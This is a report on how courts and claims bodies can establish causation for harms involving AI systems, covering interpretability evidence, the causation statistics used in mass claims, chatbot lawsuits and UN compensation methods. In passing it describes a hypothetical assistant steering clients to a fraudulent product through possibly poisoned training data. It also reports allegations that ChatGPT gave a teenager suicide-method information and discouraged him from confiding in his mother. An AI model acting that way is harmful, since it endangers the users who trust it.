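A positive result can still be more likely wrong than right. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the model registers the problem in 100 of every 1,000 files with an out-of-date record. The probe gives a positive result for 80 of those 100 and for 90 of the other 900. Only 80 of the 170 positive results, or 47%, are correct. The error rates are hard to establish, because engineers know what was in a file but not whether the model registered the problem.

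A probe can also detect information that the model carried but never used. To show that the model used it, an engineer has to alter the activations and see whether the decision changes. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) lists probing among the methods open to an investigator who has the model itself, but gives no error rates for it. It adds that activations exist only briefly and that operators rarely store them. A probe will therefore usually examine a re-run of the decision and have the same weaknesses as replay.

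Circuit tracing is meant to give a fuller explanation. An engineer disables or alters connections inside the model to find the ones that matter most for a behaviour, then presents this smaller network, the circuit, as the mechanism. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) tested whether two competent analysts would report the same mechanism. The test used GPT-2 small, an old and simple language model, and sentences such as "Anna and Tom arrived, and Tom gave the keys to", which the model should complete with "Anna".

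An analyst doing this must make seven choices, including how to disable a connection, how to score a circuit and how strict a cut-off to apply. Mahale drew every option from published work and ran 15,840 combinations, of which 7,561 produced a circuit that met the cut-off. A fixed program then turned each of these circuits into a statement of the kind a provider might file with a European regulator. Each statement listed the layers mainly responsible for the behaviour and described how widely the mechanism was spread.

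Two of these analyses picked at random reached different conclusions 73.2% of the time. The most common conclusion, reached in 41.1% of the analyses, was that the mechanism was widely spread and in the model's early layers. The second most common, reached in 28.5%, was that it was compact and in the late layers. Experts for a claimant and a provider could therefore contradict each other without either making a mistake.

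Much of the disagreement came from the size of the circuits, which ranged from ten connections to 10,000. When Mahale left size out of the statement and compared only circuits of equal size, 27.1% of pairs still disagreed about the layers. Making every analyst use the same scoring method reduced the original figure only to 59.4%. Using new test sentences barely changed the results, so an expert who repeated the analysis that way might have trusted it too much.

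The 73.2% figure gives every combination equal weight. Real analysts probably favour a few popular settings, in which case two of them would disagree less often. But an expert paid by one side can search for the setting that helps that side.

Mahale also tested whether different circuits carry out the same computation, in which case the analysts would disagree only about how to describe it. Pairs of circuits matched on whether they got a test sentence right 60% of the time, but their agreement beyond chance was almost nil (0.015 on a scale where 1 is perfect), so the circuits were not interchangeable. They did contain some information, because at equal sizes the statements based on them conflicted in 27.5% of pairs, compared with 42.3% for circuits made of random connections. The study covers one model and one task. Mahale has planned a test on a second model but not yet run it, and the conflict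 rate for a current commercial model could be higher or lower.

Experts may have trouble applying any of these methods to the systems that claims are likely to involve. As Henry recounts, interpretability researchers at Google DeepMind acknowledged in late 2025 that most available methods work poorly on the behaviour that now matters most, which involves large models, long reasoning and agents. METR's 91-page report on the Hugging Face incident doesn't mention activations.

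### Tracing a defect to training data

Training-data attribution estimates how much particular training examples contributed to an output. Dehghantanha and Homayoun describe a hypothetical financial adviser's AI assistant that starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product. Someone may have planted bad examples in the data used to adapt the model, but a corrupted document, a hidden instruction or a model update could also explain the change. Only the provider, which holds both the model and its training data, can directly test whether planted examples caused it.

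The most direct test is to retrain the model without the suspect examples and see whether the defect disappears. This may be affordable if a company adapted the model with a few thousand welfare files, but it seldom is if the suspect data was part of a large model's original training. Attribution methods estimate the result of retraining without retraining the model. An adjudicator therefore needs to know how often a method's estimates have been wrong when checked against actual retraining, preferably on a similar model.

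### Whether a court would admit it

In American federal courts, expert evidence must satisfy Rule 702. According to the National Law Review, the rule requires that the testimony help the judge or jury, rest on sufficient facts or data, come from reliable methods, and apply those methods reliably to the case. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court suggested several factors for judging reliability, none of them decisive alone: whether anyone has tested the method, whether other experts have reviewed it, how often it errs, whether standards govern its use, and whether the field generally accepts it.

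Re-scoring the woman under the points system would pass easily. Circuit tracing would have trouble with error rates and standards, because the conclusions of Mahale's test depended on choices that no standard settled. An expert would also have to explain why a method researchers had tried on short sentences was reliable for a long benefit file.

A party may also offer a system's output without any expert, such as a printout of the agency software's reasons for refusing the woman. Proposed Rule 707 would have required such output to meet the standards of Rule 702. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts the federal evidence rules, reports that it held two hearings on the proposal and received more than 70 written comments. In May 2026 it decided not to advance the rule, and Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was more than three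 years from taking effect. In June the parent committee sent the proposal back for revision and further study, according to the law firm Proskauer. The Advisory Committee then scheduled an October symposium on whether the rule was needed at all. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

The Justice Department believed that Rule 702 already covered AI-generated evidence and that the proposal addressed a speculative problem, according to Williams (2026). Other critics feared the rule would make it easier to introduce AI evidence without a human expert. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, replied that "the status quo already allows this", Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* reports.

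The law professor Jeffrey Bellin sees a narrower gap, summarised in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026). Experts must already show that the AI tools they rely on are reliable, but no rule directly stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the culprit. The same gap might let a caseworker repeat the software's own explanation of a refusal. Claims officers outside the courts often work under looser rules, so they may have to decide how much weight to give such evidence rather than whether to hear it, but they can ask the same questions about it.

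Mahale argues that experts can measure how much weight circuit evidence deserves, and does not call for excluding it altogether. The results do support an argument for exclusion, though, because a provider with thousands of defensible settings to choose from can probably find one that clears its product, and a judge would struggle to notice.

The better argument for admitting internal evidence is that experts can use it to make testable predictions. Suppose an expert in the invented case concludes that the model treats gaps in employment as a sign of fraud, and locates the activations that carry this signal. The expert predicts that suppressing the signal will reduce the woman's refusals from 90 runs in 100 to about 30, and that suppressing an unrelated signal of the same strength will change nothing. If both predictions come true, and similar ones hold for files the expert had never seen,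 the adjudicator has experimental evidence of what the model relied on, even if another analyst would draw the circuit differently.

Such an experiment is needed even when analysts agree, because, as Mahale points out in the paper on agent trajectories, evidence could be perfectly stable and "still track the wrong thing". Experiments on a model's internals can also mislead, because removing a component may put the model in a state it would never reach in ordinary use. An expert can reduce that risk by replacing the component's signal with one from a real, comparable file instead of deleting it. An internal explanation that nobody has tested in this way is better treated as a lead for investigators than as proof.

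### What an expert report should contain

An expert witness should choose the method before seeing the results. Mahale published a dated plan, drafted abstracts for both possible outcomes and logged every later deviation. The expert could file a similar plan with the adjudicator, stating which results would count against the client.

The report should also give the results for every setting a competent analyst could defend. Under Mahale's protocol, the expert lists those settings with a source for each, uses a fixed rule to turn each result into a conclusion, and reports what share of the analyses support the most common conclusion. In the GPT-2 test, even the simplest statement, which chooses between two options and is meant for a person affected by a decision, reached 72.9%, below Mahale's most lenient threshold of 80%. An adjudicator shouldn't treat a share above 50% as proof, because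 the share is not the probability that the conclusion is true. The expert should also disclose the percentage of analyses that produced no conclusion, which was 52.3% in Mahale's test.

Any claim about what the model relied on needs to be confirmed by intervention. The test needs to use the version of the model that acted and include the unaltered and placebo runs that replay requires. The expert should state the expected size of the effect beforehand, because almost any change to a model's internals will change some of its outputs.

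Finally, the other side's expert needs access to the same model version, file and code, with enough computing time to try other settings. Otherwise only the provider could discover that a favourable result depends on one choice of settings. This work would cost far more than one woman's benefit is worth, but the 24,000 people version B refused could share one examination of how it works. Each person's file would still need a cheaper check for whether the defect affected it.

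## Linking the AI system's output to a person's injury

An adjudicator with 24,000 claims may be unable to have every file rerun through the original version of the software, because of the cost or because the agency deleted that version. Refusal rates may then be the main evidence. Courts have borrowed a formula from epidemiology to draw conclusions about one person's claim from group rates like these. The formula suits decisions that software makes largely by itself, but it is much harder to use when someone reads a chatbot's words and then acts.

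### From the group to the person

The relative risk (RR) is the risk of harm with the exposure divided by the risk without it. In the invented benefits case, version B refused 16% of applicants and version A would have refused about 10% of them, so the relative risk is 1.6. Of every 16 people whom version B refused, version A would have refused ten anyway and approved the other six. The probability of causation is those six divided by the 16, which is the same as:

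probability of causation = 1 − 1/RR

For a relative risk of 1.6, this gives 37.5%. If the adjudicator knows only that version B refused a claimant, the same figure applies to her and everyone else in the queue.

The result exceeds one half only when the relative risk is above 2, and some courts have adopted this threshold as a "doubling of risk" rule. When the *Daubert* case returned to a federal appeals court in 1995, the judges held that the families had to show that Bendectin, a morning-sickness drug, more than doubled the risk of birth defects, and the families lost. Other American courts allow a claimant with a smaller relative risk to supplement it with evidence about her own case.

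If adjudicators apply the rule to the refusal rates alone, all 24,000 claimants lose, including the 9,000 or so whom the change harmed. The rule is just as crude above the threshold, because if version B had refused 31,500 people, a relative risk of 2.1, all of them would have won, including the 15,000 whom version A would also have refused. A small error in the ratio can therefore change the outcome of every claim. If each version had assessed only 500 people, and version B had refused 80 and version A 50, the relative risk would still be 1.6, but its 95% confidence interval would run from about 1.15 to 2.23, and the probability of causation from 13% to 55%.

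The adjudicator can treat groups of claimants differently. Suppose, with further invented figures, that 20,000 of the 150,000 applicants had irregular earnings, and that version B refused 8,000 of them where version A would have refused 2,000. The relative risk for this group is 4 and the probability of causation is 75%, so those 8,000 win. Among the other 130,000 applicants, version B refused 16,000 where version A would have refused 13,000. The probability of causation for this group is about 19%, so those 16,000 lose. The totals are the same as before, but 6,000 of the 9,000 people harmed now receive compensation, along with 2,000 who were not harmed by the change.

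An expert who tries enough groupings will eventually find one with a ratio above 2 by chance. The grouping is more convincing if the expert chose it before looking at the refusal rates and if it follows from a known defect, such as a fault in how version B reads payslips.

### Why 37.5% may be too low

The formula depends on two assumptions. The first is that the groups are comparable. If a recession had brought in more applicants who did not qualify, version A might have refused 12% of them instead of 10%, and the probability of causation would be only 25%. An error of this kind can favour either side.

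The other assumption is that version B approved nobody whom version A would have refused. This is often unrealistic, because new software tends to change decisions in both directions. When version B helps one person and harms another, the total number of refusals stays the same, so the harm doesn't show up in the total.

| Applicants version B approved but version A would have refused | Refusals caused by the change | Probability of causation |
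|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9,000 | 37.5% |
| 3,000 | 12,000 | 50% |
| 6,000 | 15,000 | 62.5% |
| 15,000 | 24,000 | 100% |

The two refusal rates are consistent with the last row, though it is far-fetched. Jin Tian and Judea Pearl proved in 2000 that, when the groups are comparable, 1 − 1/RR is only the lowest value the probability of causation can take. The highest is the share of people who would escape the harm without the exposure divided by the share who suffer it with the exposure, capped at 100%. Here that is 90% divided by 16%, which is over 100%, so the cap applies. From the rates alone, the probability of causation could be anywhere from 37.5% to 100%.

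The claimants still lose on those rates because they have not met their burden of proving that the true probability is above one half. But the agency cannot fairly present 37.5% as the measured probability. Running both versions on a sample of old files would show how many decisions changed in each direction, and could raise the probability above one half even if the refusal rates stayed the same.

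The formula can also understate the harm when an exposure brings forward a harm that would have happened later anyway, as the epidemiologists Sander Greenland and James Robins pointed out in 1988. If version B refused a man in March and version A would have refused him in September, he lost six months of payments because of the change. A year-end count of refusals would miss this loss, because he would have been refused by then under either version.

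### Paying in proportion

One alternative is to pay each claimant her loss multiplied by her probability of causation. If all the losses in the invented case were equal, 24,000 awards at 37.5% would cost the agency the same as 9,000 full awards. In 1984, the law professor David Rosenberg argued for proportional liability in mass-exposure cases, partly because of its effect on defendants. Under the doubling rule, a company that raises a risk by 60% pays nothing, however many people it harms, and so has little financial reason to stop.

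Proportional awards have some precedent. In *Barker v Corus* (2006), the House of Lords made employers who had exposed workers to asbestos liable only for their share of the risk of mesothelioma, a cancer. Parliament reversed the decision for that disease within months, so that victims could claim full compensation from any one responsible employer. The British nuclear industry's Compensation Scheme for Radiation-Linked Diseases pays workers part of an award if the probability that radiation at work caused their disease is at least 20%. The payment rises in steps to the full award at 50%.

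The stronger objection to this method is that it conflicts with the ordinary rule, described by Lord Hoffmann, that a fact is either proved or not. A court usually needs authority from a statute or an earlier decision to depart from that rule, while the parties to a settlement can agree to do so. A more obvious but weaker objection is that almost everyone gets the wrong amount. In the benefits case, about 9,000 people would receive little more than a third of what they lost, and 15,000 would be paid for refusals they would have received anyway. But refusing all the claims would leave the same 9,000 people with nothing.

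When compensation is proportional to the probability of causation, a product that raises a common risk by 2% would give every injured user a claim for about 2% of her loss, and handling the claims could cost more than paying them. Schemes therefore need a minimum probability, which brings back a cutoff like the one at 50%, though with less money at stake.

The defendant can also pay for more harm than it caused if claimants with proof collect in full and the percentage paid to the rest stays the same. Suppose 4,000 claimants in the benefits case prove by replay that version A would have approved them, and collect in full. The remaining 20,000 then include only 5,000 people whom the change harmed, so their probability of causation is 25%. If the adjudicator still pays them 37.5%, the agency pays for 2,500 more losses than it caused. The percentage therefore has to fall as the clearest cases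 leave the group. Presuming causation for all claimants, unless the agency disproves it, avoids setting a percentage but makes the agency pay whenever the cause remains uncertain.

### Version changes as natural experiments

All of these calculations need a believable estimate of what would have happened without the exposure. Comparing the months before and after a version change gives only a weak estimate, because the economy, the applicants or the rules may have changed too. But companies and agencies often release new software in stages, which gives investigators a comparison group from the same period.

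Suppose the agency in the invented case had instead given version B to a third of its offices in March and to the rest in June. Between winter and spring, the refusal rate rose from 10% to 17% in the early offices and from 10% to 11% in the offices still using version A. Something other than the software probably added one percentage point everywhere. Comparing the early offices before and after the change would put the probability of causation at 1 − 10/17, or 41%. Comparing them with the late offices gives 1 − 11/17, or 35%.

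This comparison works only if refusal rates in the early offices would otherwise have changed in the same way as those in the late ones. They may not have if the agency started with its best-run offices or those with the largest backlogs. Refusal rates from both groups for several months before the rollout would help show whether they had been moving together. If the agency also introduced a new cut-off score in March, the comparison measures the combined effect of the two changes. Random assignment avoids most of these problems, and software companies often use it to test one version against another. If the provider later withdraws the version and refusals fall again, that is further evidence that the version had increased them.

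Cut-off scores provide a natural experiment for testing the last step, whether the refusal caused the injury. People who lose a benefit are often poorer to begin with, so comparing their eviction rate with everyone else's would exaggerate the effect of refusal. Under the points system described earlier, the agency refuses people with 36 points and approves people with 37, and the two groups should otherwise be nearly alike. If 6% of people just below the cut-off and 2% of those just above it lost their homes within six months, the relative risk would be 3 and the probability of causation 67%. These figures are also invented, and such an estimate would apply only to people near the cut-off.

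Investigators need data on everyone the system assessed, not only on those who complain. A claims body that hears from 24,000 refused applicants cannot calculate a refusal rate unless it also knows that version B approved 126,000 others. For each person, it needs the version that processed the file, the date, the outcome, and the characteristics recorded before the decision. It also needs to know how the agency chose who got version B first.

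Errors in the version field tend to hurt claimants, so a defendant's poor exposure records can make its product look safer. If version A had in fact processed a fifth of the files labelled version B, the refusal rate for that group would appear as 14.8% instead of 16%, and the probability of causation would drop from 37.5% to about 32%.

Detecting an increase in a rare injury requires far more people. If a chatbot doubled a yearly suicide risk of ten in 100,000, comparing two groups of 20,000 users over a year would typically show two deaths in one group and four in the other, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With a million users in each group, the expected numbers would be 100 and 200. Only the largest providers have that many users on each version, and someone would still have to match the users' accounts to death records.

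### When a person acts on what a chatbot wrote

Replay can show what a corrected chatbot would have written, but not how the person would have responded. In law, a voluntary act that is independent of the defendant can also break the causal chain, so a chatbot company can argue that a suicide was such an act. The family can reply that the suicide was not independent if the chatbot encouraged it, or that a person in crisis was not acting freely.

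By late October 2026, no court had settled how to link a chatbot's output to a person's injury. Moen (2026) surveyed court dockets in *ai chatbot lawsuits* and found no case in which a court had held a chatbot company liable for a death or injury. The first substantive ruling came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, brought by the mother of a 14-year-old boy who had used the company's companion app before his death. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the claims to continue. At that stage a judge assumes the allegations are true, so the ruling did not decide what caused the boy's death.

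Judge Conway held that the app was a product so far as the claims concerned defects in the app itself, such as its alleged lack of age checks, and not the ideas expressed in it. This affects which counterfactual the but-for test should use. Whether the boy would have lived if the app had checked his age requires different evidence from whether he would have lived if a character had written something else. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026 before either question was answered, and Moen reports that the plaintiffs dismissed the case on 15 October.

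*Raine v. OpenAI* shows in more detail what chat logs contain. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents allege in their *First Amended Complaint* that he first used ChatGPT for schoolwork and later told it about his feelings and then his suicidal thoughts. They say it gave him information about suicide methods and advised him against confiding in his mother. They also say it sometimes suggested crisis resources but then continued the conversation.

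The parents also rely on counts from the logs, which Tech Policy Press' *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* sets out. OpenAI's software flagged 377 of the messages for self-harm content, and the rate rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April. By March the boy was spending nearly four hours a day on ChatGPT. If these figures are right, they are strong evidence of how long he spent on it and what OpenAI's systems detected. They are weaker evidence that the chatbot harmed him, because the same rise would appear if he was getting worse for other reasons and talking to it more.

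Counts can mislead in other ways. According to the complaint, ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, about six times as often as the boy did, but that count could include messages urging him to call a crisis line. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that OpenAI told the court ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that his death "was not caused by ChatGPT". Both counts may be correct. The referrals show that the software gave warnings, but they also suggest that repeating the same warning was not working. The parents complain that ChatGPT neither ended the conversations nor started any emergency procedure, so the adjudicator would have to consider whether either step would probably have kept him alive.

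Long use of a chatbot does not by itself show that it strongly influenced a person. What the chatbot wrote about the relevant subject may matter more than how many weeks the person used it. Researchers could test this for ordinary opinions by randomly assigning people to different chatbots, but they could not ethically run the equivalent experiment on self-harm.

A log also contains only what the user chose to type. Raine's log includes a statement that he had been suicidal since he was about 11. OpenAI relies on this statement and argues, according to Bloomberg Law, that he had shown several serious risk factors for years before he used ChatGPT. It also points to his statements that he had repeatedly reached out to people in his life, according to MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025). The log cannot confirm either account, or show what he read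 elsewhere or what his friends told him. Medical and school records from before he used ChatGPT would be better evidence of his earlier condition, and messages on his phone might show other influences.

Earlier illness does not defeat a claim by itself, since a victim's existing weakness does not break the causal chain. Its effect on the probability of causation depends on how the risk from the illness combines with the risk from the chatbot. Suppose, with invented figures, that one user has a yearly suicide risk of 2 in 100,000 and another user, who has long been ill, has a risk of 200 in 100,000. If the chatbot triples both risks, the probability of causation is 67% for each user. If it instead adds two deaths per 100,000 to both, the probability is 50% for the first user and 1% for the second. An expert who says only that the person was already at high risk has not shown which pattern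 is closer to the truth. Showing that would take a study comparing chatbot users with non-users among people who were already ill.

Gizmodo's *OpenAI Court Filing Cites Adam Raine’s ChatGPT Rule Violations* reports that OpenAI also lists "misuse" and "unforeseeable use" of ChatGPT among the possible causes. This is mostly an argument about responsibility. A teenager who breaks the terms of use may forfeit some legal protection, but the breach does not make it more likely that he would have died without the chatbot.

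Causation should be easier to examine when someone follows specific advice. In October 2026 the parents of a woman with epilepsy sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had designed a schedule for tapering off the medicine that kept her alive, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. An investigator could compare that schedule with her pharmacy records and any blood tests. If the records matched the schedule, the main remaining question would be whether she would have stopped the medicine anyway.

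One conversation can lead to several injuries, each with its own causal chain. Two lawsuits blame ChatGPT after a man killed his mother and himself. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that Judge Seeborg let both continue, partly because whether the chatbot caused the mother's death was "not necessarily coextensive" with whether it caused the son's.

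*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes 13 complaints filed over two days in October, eight of them by state attorneys general. The states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded safety claims, so a court could decide those cases without finding what caused any one person's injury.

### What jurors decided about social media

Jurors have already decided a similar question about social media. A young woman known in court as K.G.M. sued Meta and YouTube, claiming that the design of Instagram and YouTube addicted her as a child and damaged her mental health. The companies asked Judge Carolyn Kuhl to reject the claim before trial, arguing that K.G.M. had no proof that their design features, rather than the videos and posts, had harmed her. Kuhl refused in the Los Angeles Superior Court's *Minute Order* (2025) and left causation to the jury.

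The judge considered fairly modest evidence sufficient for a trial. An expert, Bagot, concluded that features such as autoplay could cause this type of harm, which is evidence of general causation. For specific causation, K.G.M. testified that endless scrolling had harmed her and that autoplay had contributed to her addiction. Meta argued that a warning would have made no difference because K.G.M. had never read the terms of service. Her lawyers' expert had proposed large, prominent warnings instead, and her mother testified that she would never have given her daughter a phone if she had known of the dangers. Such testimony is given after the injury by someone with an interest in the result, but it identifies the warning and the person who would have acted on it.

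In March 2026, jurors in Los Angeles Superior Court answered yes when asked whether Meta had been negligent in designing or operating Instagram and whether its negligence was "a substantial factor in causing harm to K.G.M." (*Verdict Form — Meta*, 2026). They also answered yes to the same causal question about Meta's failure to warn. In the *Verdict Form — YouTube* (2026), they found that YouTube's negligence was a substantial factor too. The judge had told them to consider only harm from the platforms' design or operation, according to AEI's *Why the Feel-Good K.G.M. Social Media Verdict Is Troubling*.

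California's ordinary test for causation in negligence is whether the conduct was a "substantial factor" in the harm. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) traces this test to the state supreme court's decision in *Mitchell v. Gonzales* (1991). The state's standard jury instruction defines a substantial factor as one that a reasonable person would consider to have contributed to the harm. It must be more than remote or trivial, but it need not be the only cause. According to PBS's *Instagram and YouTube found liable in landmark social media addiction trial*, Meta pointed to K.G.M.'s turbulent home life and said that none of her therapists had identified social media as the cause. Jurors could accept all of that and still find against the company under this test.

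In *Mitchell*, the court said that the substantial-factor test includes the but-for test, so a defendant should still win if the same harm would have happened anyway. The test would not help the 24,000 benefits claimants either, because nobody knows whose refusals the change caused, and calling the change a substantial factor does not identify those people.

The jurors split 10–2 on negligence and harm and 9–3 on damages, according to Daily Journal's *Landmark verdict targets social media design, awards $6 million*. A California civil verdict needs nine votes out of twelve. Insurance Journal's *Google and Meta Denied New Trial in Youth Social Media Addiction Case* (2026) reports that Judge Kuhl denied the companies a new trial in June. Associated Press' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) reports that Meta appealed in July.

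A second Los Angeles trial might have tested the same reasoning on different facts. In September the two sides argued over whether jurors should hear about alleged domestic violence in the teenagers' homes, according to Law360's *Social Media Cos., Teens Spar Over Evidence Ahead Of Trials*. Such violence could be another cause of their depression or explain why they spent so long online. Reuters' *Snap settles with two teens during trial* (2026) reports that Meta, TikTok and YouTube settled with the two plaintiffs and that Snap followed after jury selection had begun, so the jurors never had to decide. Thousands of similar cases are still pending in California. The K.G.M. verdict offers limited guidance for them because the verdict form had no space for jurors to explain how much use was enough or how they had weighed her life at home.

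## Checking thousands of claims against records and samples

The Los Angeles jurors heard weeks of evidence to decide one young woman's claim. The UN Security Council set up the UN Compensation Commission in 1991 to deal with losses from Iraq's invasion of Kuwait, and it received about 2.69 million claims. The commission decided most of them by checking claims against existing records, examining random samples and calculating awards by formula. Its *Summary of compensation sought, awarded and paid by category of claim* lists $352.5 billion sought and $52.4 billion awarded. Iraq paid out of its oil revenue and did not finish until 2022, according to The National's *Iraq ends payments to Kuwait UAE says more work needed* (2022).

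The commission sorted the claims by type and size. Category A was for people who had fled, category B for serious injuries and deaths, and category C for individual losses of up to $100,000. Larger claims from individuals, companies and governments had their own categories. Categories A and C contained 99% of the claims but received only 16% of the money.

### Matching claims to travel records

Category A covered people who had left Iraq or Kuwait between 2 August 1990, the day of the invasion, and 2 March 1991. An individual could claim $2,500 and a family $5,000, or $4,000 and $8,000 if they gave up the right to claim in other categories. According to the UN Compensation Commission's *Letter dated 3 November 1994 from the President of the Governing Council* (1994), claimants had to show only that they had left and when. They did not have to prove their losses, because the commission had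 set the payments for forced departure in advance.

The standard was low partly because about two million people had left in a hurry, many of them destitute and without papers. But governments and aid organisations had listed many of them along the way. Thirty governments, the International Organization for Migration and the UN refugee agency supplied records, including passenger lists, border-post registers, refugee-camp rosters and airline invoices for evacuation flights.

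Governments sent the claims on diskette, without the supporting documents. Software first set aside badly formatted claims, possible duplicates and claims from Iraqi nationals, who were mostly ineligible. It then searched the travel records for each remaining claimant, using details such as passport number, name, nationality, year of birth and sex. It put all names in capitals and split passport numbers into letters and digits to catch entries that clerks had typed differently. For every match, it stored the claim number, the number of the matching entry and the details that matched, so a reviewer could retrace the decision.

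A match could override what the claimant had written. Many people gave a departure date outside the period because they thought the form asked when they had first left home to work in the Gulf. If a reliable record showed that they had left within the period, the three commissioners on the category A panel accepted the claim. For a family, the panel required a match only for the person who filed, and presumed that the listed relatives had left too.

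Much of the panel's work went into deciding which records proved departure.

| Record | Panel's decision | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq's computer file of departing foreigners | Enough by itself | Iraq had supplied it and confirmed the departures |
| Kuwait's computer file of departures | Enough by itself | It covered people who left within the dates |
| Evacuation lists | Usually enough | The evacuation had involved only people from Iraq or Kuwait |
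| Records of travel through Jordan and other neighbours | Usually enough | Most evacuations began there, and governments generally confirmed where the people had come from |
| Lists showing neither arrival nor departure | Not enough | They did not show that anyone had left |

The panel filled gaps in the lists by inference. If a substantial number of the people on a list had clearly left, it assumed all of them had. If most entries had dates, it assumed the undated entries fell in the same range. It accepted phrases such as "scheduled to depart" as evidence that a person eventually left. It gave lists compiled later the same weight as lists made at the time, provided they drew on information from the time.

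These assumptions could have let through claims from people who were on a list but stayed behind. For the ten countries that had filed over 80% of the claims, the panel checked the number of claimants against outside estimates of departures. It reported that there were always fewer claimants than departures, though sometimes only slightly. Egypt had about 290,000 claims against an estimated 500,000 departures, while Sri Lanka had 88,000 against an estimate of 79,000 to 101,000. Comparing totals could expose fraud on a huge scale, but it would miss a few thousand false claims.

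In October 1994 the UN Compensation Commission approved its first 53,845 category A claims. Computer matching had verified more than 99% of them, but this was not the overall success rate of matching, because the commission had chosen these claims mainly from the successful matches. By the time of its *Carta de fecha 27 de octubre de 1995 dirigida al Presidente* (1995), the commission had settled almost 350,000 of more than 900,000 claims, nearly all by matching. Most of the remaining claims needed a different method.

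### People who were on no list

A claimant who appeared in none of the records could still succeed. The panel took a random sample of the unmatched claims from each country that had filed more than 100, and asked its government to send the paper forms and documents for the sampled claims. It reviewed claims from smaller groups one by one.

Statisticians set the sample sizes to give a margin of error of five percentage points at 95% confidence. The size depended on how varied the evidence was. In one of the panel's examples, 90% of a country's claimants said they had attached passport or visa stamps, 26% used tickets and 40% used a personal statement. The statisticians would use the share closest to 50%, here 40%, because an evenly split population needs the largest sample. The standard formula then gives roughly 370 claims, and the result is almost the same whether the country had filed 20,000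 claims or 200,000.

Reviewers graded each sampled claim as conclusive, possible or insufficient. A possible claim could become conclusive if, for example, the claimant's account of the journey fitted the route others from the same country had taken.

The panel then applied the results to everyone who had submitted the same type of evidence. *United Nations Compensation Commission* (1996), a collection of the commission's decisions and reports, gives an example with a sample of 320. In that example, 97% of the sampled claimants who had attached passport or visa stamps had proved their departure, so the panel would pay everyone from that country whose computer record listed such stamps. The figure was 88% for claimants who had attached official identity papers. If the panel considered that too low, it would have the files of people with only identity papers examined individually. People with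 no recorded evidence also got an individual review.

The commission could therefore pay claims without further checks on the basis of a sample, but it did not automatically refuse claims after a poor result. This meant that it paid some people who had not proved their case, about three in every hundred of those with passport stamps in the example. The results for each type of evidence also had a wider margin of error than the overall result. If only 20 of the 320 people had attached boarding passes, a perfect result for those 20 would be compatible with a true rate as low as 86%.

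In October 1995 the commission approved 217,513 claims based on these samples. In total, it paid 852,499 of the 923,158 category A claims, or 92%. It could also correct mistakes afterwards. One set of recommended corrections from the UN Compensation Commission (2023) reduced 3,000 category A awards and increased two, for a net saving of about $12 million.

### Estimating what people had lost

Category C was harder because the commission had to put a value on each loss. By 1996 the category had about 430,000 claims, not counting one huge Egyptian claim, and each covered three kinds of loss on average. The paperwork from countries other than Kuwait and Egypt came to seven million pages. Many claimants had used the wrong form pages, left the currency unclear or given totals that did not add up. The panel studied 2,873 claims in detail and used them to develop rules for the rest. It refined those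 rules in the UN Compensation Commission's *Letter dated 6 June 1996 from the President of the Governing Council* (1996).

Some of these rules relied on sampling. In one sample, 94% of claimants from OECD countries who said they had been held hostage or illegally detained for more than three days met the panel's criteria. In another, 99.5% of Kuwaitis who said they had been forced to hide met the criteria. The panel concluded that everyone in these groups should receive compensation based on the number of days they had stated.

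About 250,000 people claimed for clothes, furniture and other belongings. To value these losses, the commission used a regression, a formula that predicted each amount from a weighted sum of facts, including personal characteristics such as the claimant's age and marital status. Staff removed extreme and faulty entries, and software then chose the weights that brought the predictions closest to the amounts people had claimed. Each claimant received the lower of the predicted amount and the amount claimed. For example, if the formula predicted $8,000, someone who claimed $12,000 would get $8,000, and someone who claimed $5,000 would get $5,000.

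The regression predicted what similar people had claimed, which may not be what they had lost. If everyone had exaggerated by a third, the predictions would have been about a third too high. Paying the lower of the claimed and predicted amounts, however, can underpay people. Suppose two similar people claim their true losses of $12,000 and $4,000, and the formula predicts $8,000 for each. They receive $8,000 and $4,000, so one of them is $4,000 short and nobody is overpaid to balance it. The rule restrained inflated claims, but it also underpaid honest people with unusually large losses.

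Two professors from the University of Geneva, who had helped to build the models they were assessing, judged them satisfactory. In their tests, adding random data-entry errors made little difference. They noted that the models fitted somewhat less well for countries with many small claims.

For lost wages, the panel multiplied a person's stated monthly income by seven. People who had earned more than $750 a month received no more than they had claimed. Lower earners received the full result of the formula even if they had asked for less, because many of them had struggled to describe their losses on the form.

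For car claims, the panel applied a rebuttable presumption, which treats a fact as established unless the other side disproves it. It presumed that a claimed vehicle had been lost because of the invasion. Someone who had fled could hardly prove what had happened to a car left in Kuwait City. Non-Kuwaiti claimants still had to establish ownership by giving the make or model, the registration or identification number, and the original cost or value, which they might well remember. The panel then awarded the lowest of three figures: the amount claimed, the original cost or value, and the market value in a standard table.

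The commission's rules required only a "reasonable minimum" of evidence, and less for smaller claims. The UN Compensation Commission (1997) cited this rule in a later category C report, which still relied mainly on sampling and statistical modelling. The argument for requiring less evidence is that checking a $2,500 claim thoroughly can cost more than the claim is worth, and a single mistake does little damage. This argument is weaker when one defendant pays for all the mistakes, because small errors in the claimants' favour add up.

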